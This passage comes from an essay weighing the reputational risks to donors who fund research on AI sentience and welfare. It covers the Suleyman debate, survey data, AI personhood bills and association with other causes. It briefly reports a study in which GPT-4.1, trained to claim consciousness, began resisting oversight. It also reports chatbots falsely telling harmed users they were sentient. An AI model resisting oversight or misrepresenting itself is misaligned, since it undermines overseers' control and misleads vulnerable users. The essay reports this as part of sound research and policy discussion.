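Unusual work may also win support for a donor's other causes, which the test ignores. Let *g* be the expected gain, as a share of *V*, from the talent and money that a grant attracts. Spillover then outweighs the grant only when (*p* × *f* − *g*) × *V* exceeds *v*. In the invented example, if *p* × *f* is 0.5%, the large donor expects to lose 2.5 units for a grant worth 2. A gain of 0.1% of *V*, or 0.5 units, would reduce the net loss to 2 units, equal to the value of the grant. If *g* is larger than *p* × *f*,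 the large donor has more reason than the small one to make the grant.

Habryka told Moskovitz that a very substantial part of the funding that did not come through Open Philanthropy existed because of the "weirder" work. His examples of such donors were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. He thought organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute and LessWrong, and open investigation of neglected questions such as insect suffering and mind uploading, had played major roles in leading them to give. He expected that the smartest and most ethical people would become less interested in the enterprise without such work.

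Moskovitz doubted Habryka's apparent claim that Good Ventures' past grants had brought in money from these three donors. He found it counterintuitive that they would not have been involved without Open Philanthropy. He thought a different approach might have built a much larger coalition, and said he had watched the movement become less and less appealing to other funders. He also suggested that Habryka treat the episode as evidence of how attractive these ideas were to people he might want on his side. Habryka agreed that he should shift his view somewhat in that direction.

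Habryka and Moskovitz were partly arguing about different claims. Strange ideas that would have circulated anyway could have attracted Tallinn, in which case Habryka is right about what attracts donors and Moskovitz is right that Good Ventures' grants had little to do with it. Settling the matter would require knowing when each large donor became interested, what persuaded them, and which potential donors looked and left. A list of current funders omits those who left, so it makes unusual work seem more attractive than it is. Nobody in the thread had such data, and Moskovitz said he had no good way of resolving the disagreement. Habryka's examples also provide little evidence about digital minds in particular, though mind uploading is a related subject.

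An animal welfare advocate in the same thread thought that stunning farmed shrimp before slaughter could attract funding only because people had earlier been willing to explore strange ideas. The advocate added that research on wild animals began with ideas that carried real PR risk but now looks like ordinary science to most outsiders. If fields often develop like this, *p* falls as they mature, so early donors bear most of the reputational cost and later donors can fund a respectable field.

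### Fixed standards and guesses about outrage

All these calculations require a donor to guess who might be offended, and some people think the habit of guessing is itself harmful. Salamon (2021), in *"PR" is corrosive; "reputation" is not*, an essay on LessWrong, argued that managing PR differs from protecting a reputation. People who protect their reputation, honour or good name try to keep to a fixed standard and to be known for keeping to it. Her example was the Lannister family in *Game of Thrones*, which is known for always paying its debts. A gentleman who fought a duel in 1800 was also showing that he met a standard, even if it wasn't explicit.

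Someone managing PR has no such standard. They try to predict which words or actions will upset "people", especially the media, and then avoid them. Salamon thought this process was prone to self-reinforcing fears and likely to stop people from communicating anything at all. As a sign of the difference, she noted that people think they need an outside consultant for PR but can judge for themselves what their honour requires. She advised anyone worrying about PR to ask instead what would protect their good name.

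What donors call reputational risk includes much of what she calls PR. The *p* × *f* × *V* test is a PR calculation in her sense. Moskovitz's worry about *Terminator* was also about PR, since it concerned what outsiders would wrongly infer. His unwillingness to be responsible for certain grantees is closer to her idea of honour. He told Habryka that he was only trying to get back "into integrity" with his own values.

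Salamon offered no data, and one later reviewer on the site accepted only part of the argument. The reviewer agreed that keeping to a standard is a bounded task, unlike avoiding all offence, but was unsure that "honour" and "PR" were the right names for the two. The reviewer also thought people should check whether the claim about jumping at shadows was true of themselves rather than treat it as a general fact. Another reviewer found the honour frame helpful but wanted more advice on how to adopt it.

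Her view has some support among people who work with foundations. An opinion piece published by Philea (2026), a European philanthropy association, argues that behaviour at odds with an organisation's stated values, if handled poorly, can do much more long-term harm to its reputation than outside criticism, and that such behaviour often prompts the criticism. A funder that publishes its criteria for choosing causes takes this risk when it rejects a cause because of how it looks, especially if it doesn't explain why. One commenter in the 2024 thread warned that neutral outsiders would find it credible to call Open Philanthropy a shady, billionaire-funded group that made large decisions without explaining them.

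A donor could apply Salamon's advice to AI sentience by adopting a rule in advance, such as funding open inquiry but not campaigns for chatbot rights, and publishing the reasons for each grant. They would then know whether they had kept to the rule without having to predict the next hostile article. But the rule can't prevent such articles, and if readers misunderstand the research and take AI safety less seriously as a result, that still harms people whose work depends on the donor's other grants, even if the donor behaved honourably.

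## The fear of appearing to treat chatbots as people

Anthropomorphism means attributing human mental states to something without adequate grounds. A donor who funds research on AI sentience may face that charge even if they are sure that no existing chatbot feels anything. People who make the charge confuse the claim that present chatbots are sentient with the claim that AI sentience deserves study. The confusion is natural, though, and a donor can't do much about it without understanding its source.

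### Why a grant looks like a belief

Few people pay to investigate something they consider impossible, so an outsider who hears about a grant can infer that the donor thinks sentient AI is at least possible. An outsider who concludes from the grant that the donor thinks chatbots are sentient now is mistaken.

It is partly reasonable, though mistaken, to infer from a grant that the donor believes chatbots are sentient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider assumes 5% of wealthy donors believe this. All of those believers would fund the research, and so would 10% of the other donors. Believers who fund it would then make up 5% of all donors, and non-believers who fund it would make up 9.5%, so news of a grant should raise the outsider's estimate that the donor is a believer from 5% to about 34%. If half of the non-believers funded such work, the estimate would rise only to about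 10%. A donor's reputation therefore depends partly on how many ordinary donors fund the same research.

The field's vocabulary makes the confusion worse, because "AI welfare" and "digital minds" sound as if the welfare and the minds already exist. TechCrunch's *Microsoft AI chief says it's 'dangerous' to study AI consciousness* (2025) accurately described the field as asking when, *if ever*, AI models might have experiences. The same passage assured readers who found the idea "a little out there" that they were not alone.

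### Blake Lemoine and what followed

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, publicly claimed that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient. Google dismissed him that year, saying he had broken its employment and data security policies. His dismissal is poor evidence of what happens to people who only ask whether AI could be sentient, because he asserted that an existing system was and took a dispute with his employer to the press. Many people still associate the subject with his story. Kahn (2025) returned to it in *We should have seen 'seemingly-conscious AI' coming*, which discussed a much later warning about chatbots for Fortune.

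Later in 2022, the philosopher David Chalmers took up the same question before a large audience at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. According to MIT Technology Review's *Minds of machines* (2023), Chalmers said that if he had come across such systems in the 1990s, before anyone knew how they might work, he would have thought there was a good chance they were conscious. Knowing how they worked, he disagreed with Lemoine because he thought they lacked too many of the potential requirements for consciousness.

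Companies have since become much more willing to employ people to study AI sentience. Google researchers organised a conference on AI consciousness three years after the dismissal, according to *Digital minds in 2025*. Anthropic hired Kyle Fish as an AI welfare researcher, as well as Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written about whether AI systems could be moral patients. In its 2026 call, Longview Philanthropy reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had hired people to work on such questions in the past year. A mid-2026 edition of the Digital Minds Newsletter describes a paper by Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind on how a society might live with deep disagreement over whether AI is conscious.

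This makes it harder to infer that anyone who funds the research believes AI is sentient. But AI companies are awkward allies for a donor worried about appearances, because cynics can suspect them of wanting the chatbots they sell to seem alive. The companies also face risks themselves. The chief executive of the law firm Akerman warned that Anthropic's speculation about consciousness could expose businesses that use its AI to heavy regulation, according to Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* (2026).

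Claiming that a current chatbot is conscious still attracts ridicule. In 2026, after three days of conversation with Claude, the biologist Richard Dawkins announced that it was conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called him "very likely wrong", and others mocked him. The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the mockery mostly unfair. The philosopher Jeff Sebo said that current systems were unlikely to be conscious but that Dawkins was right to ask with an open mind. A funder needs the public to recognise a position roughly like Sebo's.

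### Suleyman's argument

The most prominent critic of this research is Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI and a co-founder of DeepMind. He objects to "seemingly conscious AI", which is not conscious but imitates consciousness so well that its claims are indistinguishable from a person's. *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (Suleyman, 2025) argues roughly as follows.

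1. Developers can build such a system within two or three years, by combining fluent language, an empathetic personality, long memory, claims of experience, an apparent sense of self, apparent motives, planning and autonomy. They need no new kind of training.
2. People naturally attribute consciousness to things that remember, talk and act. Nobody can conclusively rebut a claim that a machine suffers, because consciousness is inaccessible from outside and the science of detecting it is in its infancy.
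3. Many people will therefore come to believe that their AI is conscious, whatever the truth, and some will campaign on its behalf.
4. Those beliefs will feed delusions and dependence, divide people politically, and distort moral priorities.
5. Academic work on "model welfare" will make all of this worse, so it is "both premature, and frankly dangerous".
6. Companies should therefore avoid building such systems, and should design AI that keeps reminding users what it is.

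Suleyman ends the essay by saying that an AI must not trigger human empathy by claiming to suffer.

Suleyman's predictions about what developers can build and how users will react are plausible, and they don't depend on whether a machine could ever be conscious. But he gives almost no support for his claim about model welfare, which is the one that matters to a donor. He quotes academics who think there is a duty to consider beings with a non-negligible chance of consciousness, then lists the harms he expects. He doesn't show that people who form delusions about chatbots have heard of this work, or that they would form fewer delusions without it.

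Suleyman's essay also supports part of the field. He wants companies to build on research into how people interact with AI. He says interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will surely help people understand how AI relates to consciousness, though probably too late. A donor could accept everything he says about illusions and conclude that someone should fund studies of why users fall for them.

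Later in 2025 Suleyman objected to the research more directly. In a CNBC interview reproduced in Newsio's *Microsoft AI chief says only biological beings can be conscious* (2025), he said that only biological beings can be conscious. Of projects suggesting that machines might be, he said, "I don't think that is work that people should be doing." If he is right about biology, nobody can wrong a chatbot by denying that it has feelings, and searching for those feelings is a waste of money. But his view is contested, and finding out whether it is correct would require some of the research he opposes. Will and colleagues report that Christian de Weerd argued in 2026 that the view remains underdeveloped as a research programme.

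### Replies to Suleyman

Robert Long, who runs the AI welfare research group Eleos AI, challenged Suleyman's statement that there is "zero evidence" of conscious AI today. Long pointed out that the research Suleyman cited concludes that there are no obvious technical barriers to building conscious systems in the near future. This fairly corrects the impression that the research is simply negative, but it doesn't quite refute Suleyman, who was talking about present systems. It is a stronger objection to his claim that debating real consciousness is a distraction, since a question about systems that may arrive soon is worth some preparation.

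Larissa Schiavo, who leads communications for Eleos, told TechCrunch that people can worry about several things at once (reposted in AI News, 2025). That is true of society as a whole but less true of a single donor. Moskovitz, for example, complained in 2024 that he could not take on another subject to worry about.

Other critics disputed Suleyman's account of the problem. He holds that seemingly conscious AI will arise only if somebody deliberately engineers it. In an article published by IBM, Francesca Rossi replied that developers may add language, memory and empathy because each is useful, and create the illusion without intending to. Suleyman partly concedes this in his essay, which calls these capabilities both useful and apparently inevitable. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argued that the deeper problem is overreliance on technology in general, and that false assurances about what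 machines can be will not solve it.

In 2026 Suleyman repeated his case in the journal *Nature* and called for national laws requiring AI systems to dispel the illusion that they are sentient. He and colleagues at Microsoft AI also published a paper that sorts the risks by likelihood and severity. They judged harms to individuals, such as emotional dependence, already highly probable, and harms to society less probable but more severe. In a post on LessWrong, Stephen Martin criticised the paper for not disclosing the authors' financial conflict of interest and for leaving out the risks of wrongly denying consciousness. The conflict is real, because Microsoft would face awkward obligations if its products turned out to be moral patients. But the omission matters more, because a donor has to weigh the risks of wrongly denying consciousness against those of wrongly attributing it, and the paper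 covers only the latter.

### Whether the research is foolish

Suleyman thinks the research does harm. Many people object more simply that it is foolish. In terms of the test for spillover, they are saying that *v*, the direct value of a grant, is close to zero. If they are wrong, the donor loses only some of these critics' good opinion. Any harm to users, by contrast, would come from the research itself, even if no journalist ever found out who paid for it.

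The more careful critics object to the methods without calling the question silly. Yunze Xiao and collaborators argue that developers shape the systems whose welfare they then assess, so welfare scores have no external check. Reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the model appeared to have been trained in how to answer questions about its welfare. Researchers in the field share some of these doubts. Long told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that when Claude says it gets lonely between conversations, there are reasons to ask, "Do you really, though?" Such doubts are a good reason to choose methods carefully. They also show that someone can spend a career on AI welfare without believing what chatbots say about themselves.

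Whether the question looks foolish depends on the audience, and surveys give some idea of how audiences differ. *Digital minds in 2025* summarises two, one by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues and one by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) covers the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute has run in several waves since 2021. Will and colleagues describe surveys by Hamid Moradi and colleagues and by the organisation Clearer Thinking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives results from PhilPapers, a survey of professional philosophers.

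| Survey | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreksler and colleagues (2025) | 582 AI researchers and 838 US participants | Chance that AI with subjective experience exists by 2034 | Median of 25% among researchers and 30% among the public |
| Caviola and Saad (2025) | 67 experts | Chance of conscious AI | Most gave at least 4.5% for 2025 and at least 50% by 2050 |
| AIMS (2021 and 2023) | Nationally representative | Perceived mind in AI, and moral concern for its welfare | "Surprisingly high" in 2021, and significantly higher in 2023 |
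| Moradi and colleagues (2026) | 553 academics in various disciplines | Consciousness of current language models | About half attributed some degree of it |
| Clearer Thinking (2026) | 403 US participants | Ranking of 16 concerns about AI | AI suffering came last by a substantial margin |
| PhilPapers (2020) | Professional philosophers | Whether current AI systems are conscious | 3.39% accepted or leaned towards this; 82.42% rejected or leaned against it |

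The newsletter describes the 25% as the median estimate in the survey of 582 researchers, so a typical researcher thought there was a one-in-four chance that a conscious AI would exist by 2034. *AI and Consciousness*, a draft book by Schwitzgebel (2025), says that 25% "expected" AI consciousness within ten years, which sounds like a quarter of the researchers. The newsletter is more likely to be right, because Caviola co-wrote it and also worked on the survey.

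The gap between the philosophers and the academics is also smaller than it looks. The philosophers answered in 2020, before ChatGPT, and were counted only if they accepted or leaned towards the view that AI is already conscious, whereas Moradi and colleagues counted anyone who attributed "some degree" of consciousness to a language model. Caviola and Saad's experts may take the possibility more seriously than most because they chose to study it. Even so, they typically put the chance that conscious AI existed by 2025 at only 4.5%.

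A donor who takes future AI sentience seriously therefore holds an opinion that is common among AI researchers. Ordinary Americans seem to consider AI sentience possible but unimportant. The AIMS survey found rising concern, but people can care more about AI welfare than they used to and still rank it below fifteen other worries. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, a Sentience Institute report claims that samples from Prolific, an online service that finds survey participants, may significantly understate the public's moral concern for AI.

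None of the published summaries mentions a question about whether anyone should fund this research, or what respondents would think of a donor who did. The AIMS survey comes closest, with questions about policies such as a ban on developing sentient AI, but someone might favour a ban and also want research that would help to enforce it. Ali Ladak and collaborators developed a scale for how far people devalue AI systems because they are not biological, and found that scores predict choices about charity. This suggests some people would think less of the cause, but the scale doesn't measure their opinion of its funders. The surveys are therefore of little use for estimating the chance that a grant would attract hostile attention.

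### Whether it encourages false beliefs

Some users come to harm while believing that a chatbot is conscious. Etienne Brisson, founder of a support group, the Human Line Project, told The Guardian that belief in AI sentience is the most common delusion among its members. Jared Moore and collaborators analysed more than 391,000 messages from 19 users who had suffered psychological harm. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and these claims were associated with romantic interest and delusional thinking in the users.

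The researchers chose those 19 people because they had been harmed, so the study can't show how common the problem is or whether the chatbots' claims caused the delusions. The psychiatrist John Torous considers the popular label "AI psychosis" too vague to be useful. He and his co-authors distinguish cases in which AI triggers a psychosis from cases in which it amplifies one, contributes to the content of the delusions, or becomes what they are about. They say AI rarely seems to be the trigger in clinical practice.

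In Moore's data, the false claims of sentience came from the chatbots themselves, so withdrawing a philosopher's grant would not change them. The remaining worry is that research lends these claims authority. A user who already suspects that a chatbot loves them might be more convinced after reading that scientists take AI consciousness seriously, but the same user might also read that most of those scientists think current chatbots are probably not conscious.

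No published experiment seems to test which effect is larger. The nearest is by Janet Pauketat and collaborators, who found that people perceive more of a mind in an AI, and give it more moral consideration, when it is described as "sentient" than when it is described as "autonomous". Kang and collaborators found that people see a model as more conscious when its text reflects on its own thinking or expresses emotion. Both results support Suleyman's advice about product design. Neither shows how people react when they hear that somebody is investigating whether AI is sentient, rather than claiming that it is.

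A donor could fund the missing experiment quite cheaply. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a news item about a grant for research on AI sentience, the same item with an added sentence saying that experts doubt current chatbots are conscious, or an unrelated item about AI. They could then ask all three groups whether chatbots have feelings and what they think of the donor. The answers would measure the harm to users and to the donor's standing.

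People in the field have also done some work to reduce false beliefs about AI consciousness. Caviola, Saad and collaborators launched an online guide for people who think their AI may be conscious. James Chua and collaborators trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to claim that it was conscious, and found that it also began to resist oversight and express other preferences it hadn't been trained to express. This research on what models say about their own consciousness gives companies a practical reason not to build models that make such claims.

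### Attention taken from human harms

Other critics think the subject draws attention and money away from people. Mark MacCarthy, writing for the Brookings Institution, thinks society should spend its limited resources on other problems. John Dorsch and collaborators would put the Amazon ahead of AI welfare because nobody knows whether AI can suffer. In The Guardian, Virginia Dignum called AI consciousness a red herring. Andrzej Porębski and Jakub Figura warn that companies could use claims about AI rights to avoid regulation.

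These critics worry about losing different things. Those concerned about money need to compare the research with whatever the donor would otherwise have funded, which for Good Ventures might have been work on AI safety or hen welfare. The field is small enough that cancelling all of it would free little money for anything else. The objection is stronger against a particular donor who has a better use for the same dollars, but that is an argument about priorities and would hold equally well even if nobody found the research odd.

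*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a report on assessing AI consciousness, warns that crediting AI with consciousness it lacks could divert concern from humans and animals and put unwarranted limits on how people monitor and test AI systems. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that allegedly encouraged a user to harm himself. If the law protected such a system as a conscious being, shutting it down could become legally and ethically difficult. These harms would follow from wrongly concluding that an AI is conscious, and research that correctly found no sentience would help to prevent them. Critics of this research have a stronger case if it can't produce reliable answers and people come to believe in conscious AI anyway.

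### How funders word their calls

Funders have responded to these worries by presenting the work as a way to avoid two opposite mistakes: over-attribution, or crediting AI systems with experiences they don't have, and under-attribution, or denying experiences they do have. Longview Philanthropy asks in its 2026 call how governance can balance the two risks while remaining open to revision. It warns against both excessive sympathy and denying future evidence about models' internal states. It repeatedly pairs "potentially" or "actually" sentient AI with "seemingly" sentient AI, so an applicant could propose studying how the public reacts to chatbots without assuming that any chatbot feels anything. It also offers to fund opinion tracking and a pool of publicly trusted experts.

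This partly answers the charge of foolishness, because even a critic who is certain that machines can't be conscious has some reason to want over-attribution studied. It doesn't help defend the rest of the portfolio, though. The same critic will think it a waste of money to fund research on what would make an AI's experiences pleasant or unpleasant, however balanced the introduction.

Wording alone is also a weak signal, because a donor who privately believed that chatbots were sentient could publish the same call. Spending is a stronger signal because it is harder to fake. If a funder also supports serious sceptics, outsiders have much less reason to see its grants as a declaration of belief. Longview's call invites religious scholars, among others, which leaves room for funding sceptics. Pope Leo XIV wrote in his 2026 encyclical on AI that AI systems do not undergo experiences or feel joy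 and pain, while the Catholic philosopher Brian Cutter argues that a sufficiently human-like machine could receive a soul. A programme that funded both sides of that dispute would be hard to caricature.

The two-sided framing answers Suleyman's worry about users better, because it makes the harm he describes a subject of the research. Whether it protects users depends on what reaches them. When Anthropic let Claude end abusive conversations, The Guardian reported in its headline that the chatbot could close "distressing" chats to protect its "welfare". The quotation marks distanced the newspaper somewhat from those words, but a delusional reader might not notice them. Companies that adopt such measures will find it harder to seem neutral than scholars who publish papers.

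Anthropic's experience also suggests that balanced language won't satisfy every critic. In the document that sets out Claude's intended values, the company says it wants neither to overstate the chance that Claude is a moral patient nor to dismiss it. The writer Luiza Jarovsky singled out that document for promoting anthropomorphism, and wants companies that spread unscientific claims of conscious AI to be held legally accountable for any resulting harm. Caviola and Austin Smith interviewed 29 experts on the governance of digital minds, and most preferred quiet institution-building over public advocacy that people could dismiss as AI hype.

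The framing does little to answer critics who want the money spent on people, since even a perfectly balanced programme costs money. It also doesn't resolve Moskovitz's worry about AI safety, because outsiders could read a neutral call for proposals and still confuse the two subjects. Longview may encourage the confusion by asking applicants to discuss both together.

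## Association with other controversial causes

A project or its donor suffers harm by association when people judge it by something else that shares its donor, staff or arguments. Moskovitz's trouble in San Francisco over Chesa Boudin is an example.

Research on AI sentience might make AI safety look silly, or campaigners for chatbot rights might make research on AI sentience look silly. A donor has good reason to assess two causes together if they share a premise, because evidence against the premise weakens both. If they share only supporters, evidence against one is almost irrelevant to the merits of the other. The public may still come to dislike them together, but a donor should count that as reputational spillover, not as a sign that the research is worse than it looked.

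Outsiders can learn a little about a cause from what else its supporters have backed. Someone who saw a group endorse a fraud may reasonably trust its next recommendation less. Moskovitz said that after FTX collapsed, outsiders saw him as just another "adherent of SBF's worldview", referring to FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. But a donor who can read a proposal can judge it much better from its contents than from a list of its supporters.

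### AI safety and the *Terminator* films

Moskovitz complained in 2024 that work on digital minds brings to mind "Terminator scenarios". His point was that a machine becoming conscious is only one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe. He later clarified that he was not arguing against the research.

The danger from AI does not depend on consciousness. A program that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. The central premise of AI safety, that very capable systems may act in ways their developers did not intend, would still hold if no machine could be sentient.

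Still, the two fields share some research questions as well as donors. One commenter in the 2024 thread wanted researchers to investigate AI systems' preferences so that people could offer the systems deals, such as paying one to reveal that its goals differ from its developers'. Another doubted that this would work, because the system would suspect a trick. Ozzie Gooen stressed that he was uncertain, but thought that most questions about digital minds could wait until after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work. A reader replied that people could have said the same about farm animals, and that factory farming is harder to undo now that so many people eat its products.

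The fields can also conflict. Yoshua Bengio, who founded the Montreal institute that received one of the 2021 grants, has warned that legal rights for AI might prevent people from shutting down dangerous systems. According to *Digital minds in 2025*, Bradford Saad sees Bengio's proposal for a safer, non-agentic AI as a chance for the two camps to cooperate. A donor who funds both fields should therefore assess their proposals together where they overlap, for example by checking that a measure meant to protect a model does not make it harder to control. The potential for conflict does not justify rejecting a proposal from one field to protect the other's image.

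Nobody seems to have measured whether the public confuses the two subjects in the way Moskovitz feared. Some prominent people in AI safety have publicly opposed advocates of AI rights. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, co-wrote a long paper against AI personhood. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, testified in favour of an Ohio bill that would declare AI systems nonsentient, according to FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025). A legislator who heard that testimony would have trouble believing that AI safety is all about conscious robots. But few people hear committee testimony, and many have seen films such as *The Terminator*, which may encourage the confusion.

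### Insects, uploads and the far future

Forum readers listed digital minds with insects and wild animals in 2024 because Good Ventures had declined to fund all three. Outsiders who group digital minds with other causes are partly following the field's own publications. *Digital minds in 2025* reports that an organisation called AI for Animals renamed itself Sentient Futures and widened its remit to include digital minds. The same newsletter points readers to grants for whole brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a brain in software, often called mind uploading.

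Each of these causes shares a premise with research on AI sentience but also depends on a further premise that the research does not require.

| Cause | What it shares with research on AI sentience | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Insect welfare | Beings very unlike humans might suffer | Insects are likely enough to suffer, and people can help them cheaply enough |
| Wild animal welfare | Moral concern should not stop at humans | People should try to relieve suffering that nature causes |
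| Preventing extreme suffering | Software might suffer, possibly in a great many copies | The worst suffering should take priority over most other goods |
| Mind uploading | Consciousness might be able to run on a computer | A copied brain would be feasible and worth making |
| Longtermism | Many future beings might be digital | Improving the far future is among the most important things to do now |

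A donor can reject everything in the last column and still fund a study of whether language models have anything like pain. But someone who thinks moral concern should stop at humans has a reason to reject several of these causes at once, and can fairly judge them together.

The philosopher Ned Block argues that views on which AI can be conscious are in tension with views on which simple animals can be. For example, a donor might give equal odds to two theories. If consciousness requires biology, the donor thinks there is a 40% chance that insects are sentient and no chance that AI ever will be. If it depends only on how a system processes information, the chances are 10% for insects and 30% for AI. Averaging the two theories gives 25% for insects and 15% for AI. Strong evidence for the biological theory would raise the figure for insects towards 40% and lower the figure for AI towards zero,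 so a donor who dropped both causes in response would be making a mistake about insects.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, is the best-known criticism of bundled causes and treats them as one ideology. The acronym covers transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements supply much of the motive for building AGI, that this motive is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes persist in the movement to build AGI. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can test them for safety.

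James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had replied to an earlier version of the argument in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They thought the TESCREAL label worked like a conspiracy theory and left out people on the political left who hold some of the same ideas. The two sides disagree less about the connections between people than about what those connections imply. Several of these movements do share thinkers and donors, and that history can explain why particular people started to ask about digital minds, but it can't show whether a machine could suffer.

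A donor to AI sentience research could easily attract the label even though AI sentience is not one of the seven items in the acronym, because some longtermists and transhumanists take a strong interest in digital populations. But Gebru and Torres's criticism of those who want to build AGI fits the research badly, since someone might study AI sentience in order to discourage developers from building sentient systems. The critique gives a donor reason to expect reputational damage by association among one group of academics and their readers, but much less reason to change their opinion of a particular study.

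### Campaigns for and against AI personhood

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, distinguish two grounds for granting it. Natural personhood belongs to a being because of what it is, and they think it requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time. Juristic personhood is a practical convenience that lets a corporation, for example, own property. Thirteenth-century church lawyers used a similar idea to let monasteries hold certain rights even though they had no souls.

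Only natural personhood shares a premise with research on AI sentience. A company can sign a contract without feeling anything, and so, in principle, could an AI agent. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have proposed an "Algorithmic Corporation" so that courts can identify which AI agent caused a harm. The proposal would have the same merits even if no machine had experiences. A finding that an AI system was sentient would not settle whether it should be a person, since the law can protect animals from cruelty without making them persons.

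Researchers and campaigners do overlap, though. *Digital minds in 2025* lists an article in The Guardian in which Jacy Reese Anthis of the Sentience Institute said it was time to prepare for AI personhood. It also describes the United Foundation for AI Rights, whose co-founders, Michael Samadi and an AI called Maya, regard bans on AI personhood as erasing voices that have not yet been allowed to speak. Press coverage of a cautious researcher's grant may also feature campaigners like these.

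Opponents of personhood are better organised. The Digital Minds Newsletter (2026) reports that the historian Yuval Harari called for a global ban at Davos, and that a coalition of labour unions, faith groups and AI researchers put "No AI Personhood" among the demands of its *Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Hoel and Aguirre connect personhood directly to the research, naming a growing commitment to AI welfare as one source of the pressure for AI rights. But they recommend building AI with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. Engineers could hardly do that without some idea of what makes a system conscious, so even this proposal gives donors a reason to fund the science.

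At least four American states have laws against AI personhood. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the legal definition of a "person". FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records a vote of 93 to 2 on the measure.

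Elsewhere the bills have mostly stalled:

- **Ohio.** House Bill 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient for all legal purposes, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. Its sponsor, Thad Claggett, also chairs the committee considering it. In November 2026 he said that none of the committee's eight AI bills was ready for a vote, as News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* reported. Any bill that Ohio has not enacted by 31 December dies, according to The National Law Review's *Ohio Lame Duck Legislative Update* (2026).
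- **South Carolina.** House Bill 3796 went to the House Judiciary Committee when its sponsors introduced it in January 2025. The bill's official history, South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 3796* (2025), showed no further step a year later. Rost listed it as pending in June 2026, but he also listed Tennessee's, which was already law.
- **Washington.** House Bill 2029 went to the House Civil Rights and Judiciary Committee in February 2025. BillTrack50 (2025) still showed that as its last action in June 2026, after the legislature had adjourned for the year.
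- **Oklahoma.** The House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after 21 April, and HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that the sponsor hoped to bring back some of his ideas.
- **Missouri.** A Senate committee heard testimony in March 2026 on a bill to declare AI nonsentient, and a similar bill had not reached the House floor, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026).

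The sponsors' stated reasons suggest that research on AI sentience did not provoke these bills, so the bills are probably not strong evidence that funding it would harm a donor's reputation by association. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2029* (2025) lists AI with bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. It came three months after voters in the city of Everett gave legal rights to a river, and its sponsor was objecting to what he called a radical agenda against development. In Tennessee, the sponsors cited AI candidates on ballots, robot chief executives and tragedies involving AI companions, according to Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

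Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill against AI personhood, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reports that he mainly wanted to stop companies from blaming their software for car crashes and harm to children. He also mentioned people who wanted to marry AI companions and were asking whether such systems were sentient, but the confusion he described came from using chatbots. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) reports that Claggett likewise wants to rule out "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence.

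Legislators can pursue liability without taking any position on sentience. *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) describes a plan to do roughly that. The Ohio and Missouri bills go further and settle by statute the question the research is meant to investigate. When someone asked the Ohio sponsor how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he appealed to the belief that humans bear God's image.

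Rost worries that such laws could discourage research even though they don't restrict its funding. He compares them to the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred the US Centers for Disease Control from using its funds to promote gun control. The amendment did not ban research on gun violence, but he says that funding for it fell by 96%. The comparison is a bit strained, because Congress was telling an agency how to use its own budget, whereas a private foundation can ignore a state's definition of a person. A public university in Ohio or Missouri might be more easily deterred, and a donor planning a grant there should probably ask the university about this.

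### Whether the predicted criticism has appeared

The commenter who searched for critical coverage in 2024 found that nearly all of it was about fears of AI catastrophe, FTX or billionaire philanthropy. The one possible exception the commenter could think of among the areas Good Ventures had left was Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that effective altruists had used for conferences. Another participant pointed out that buying it drew criticism because it looked inconsistent with the movement's values, not because it was weird. If that is typical, the strangeness of a research question is a poor predictor of how badly the press will treat it.

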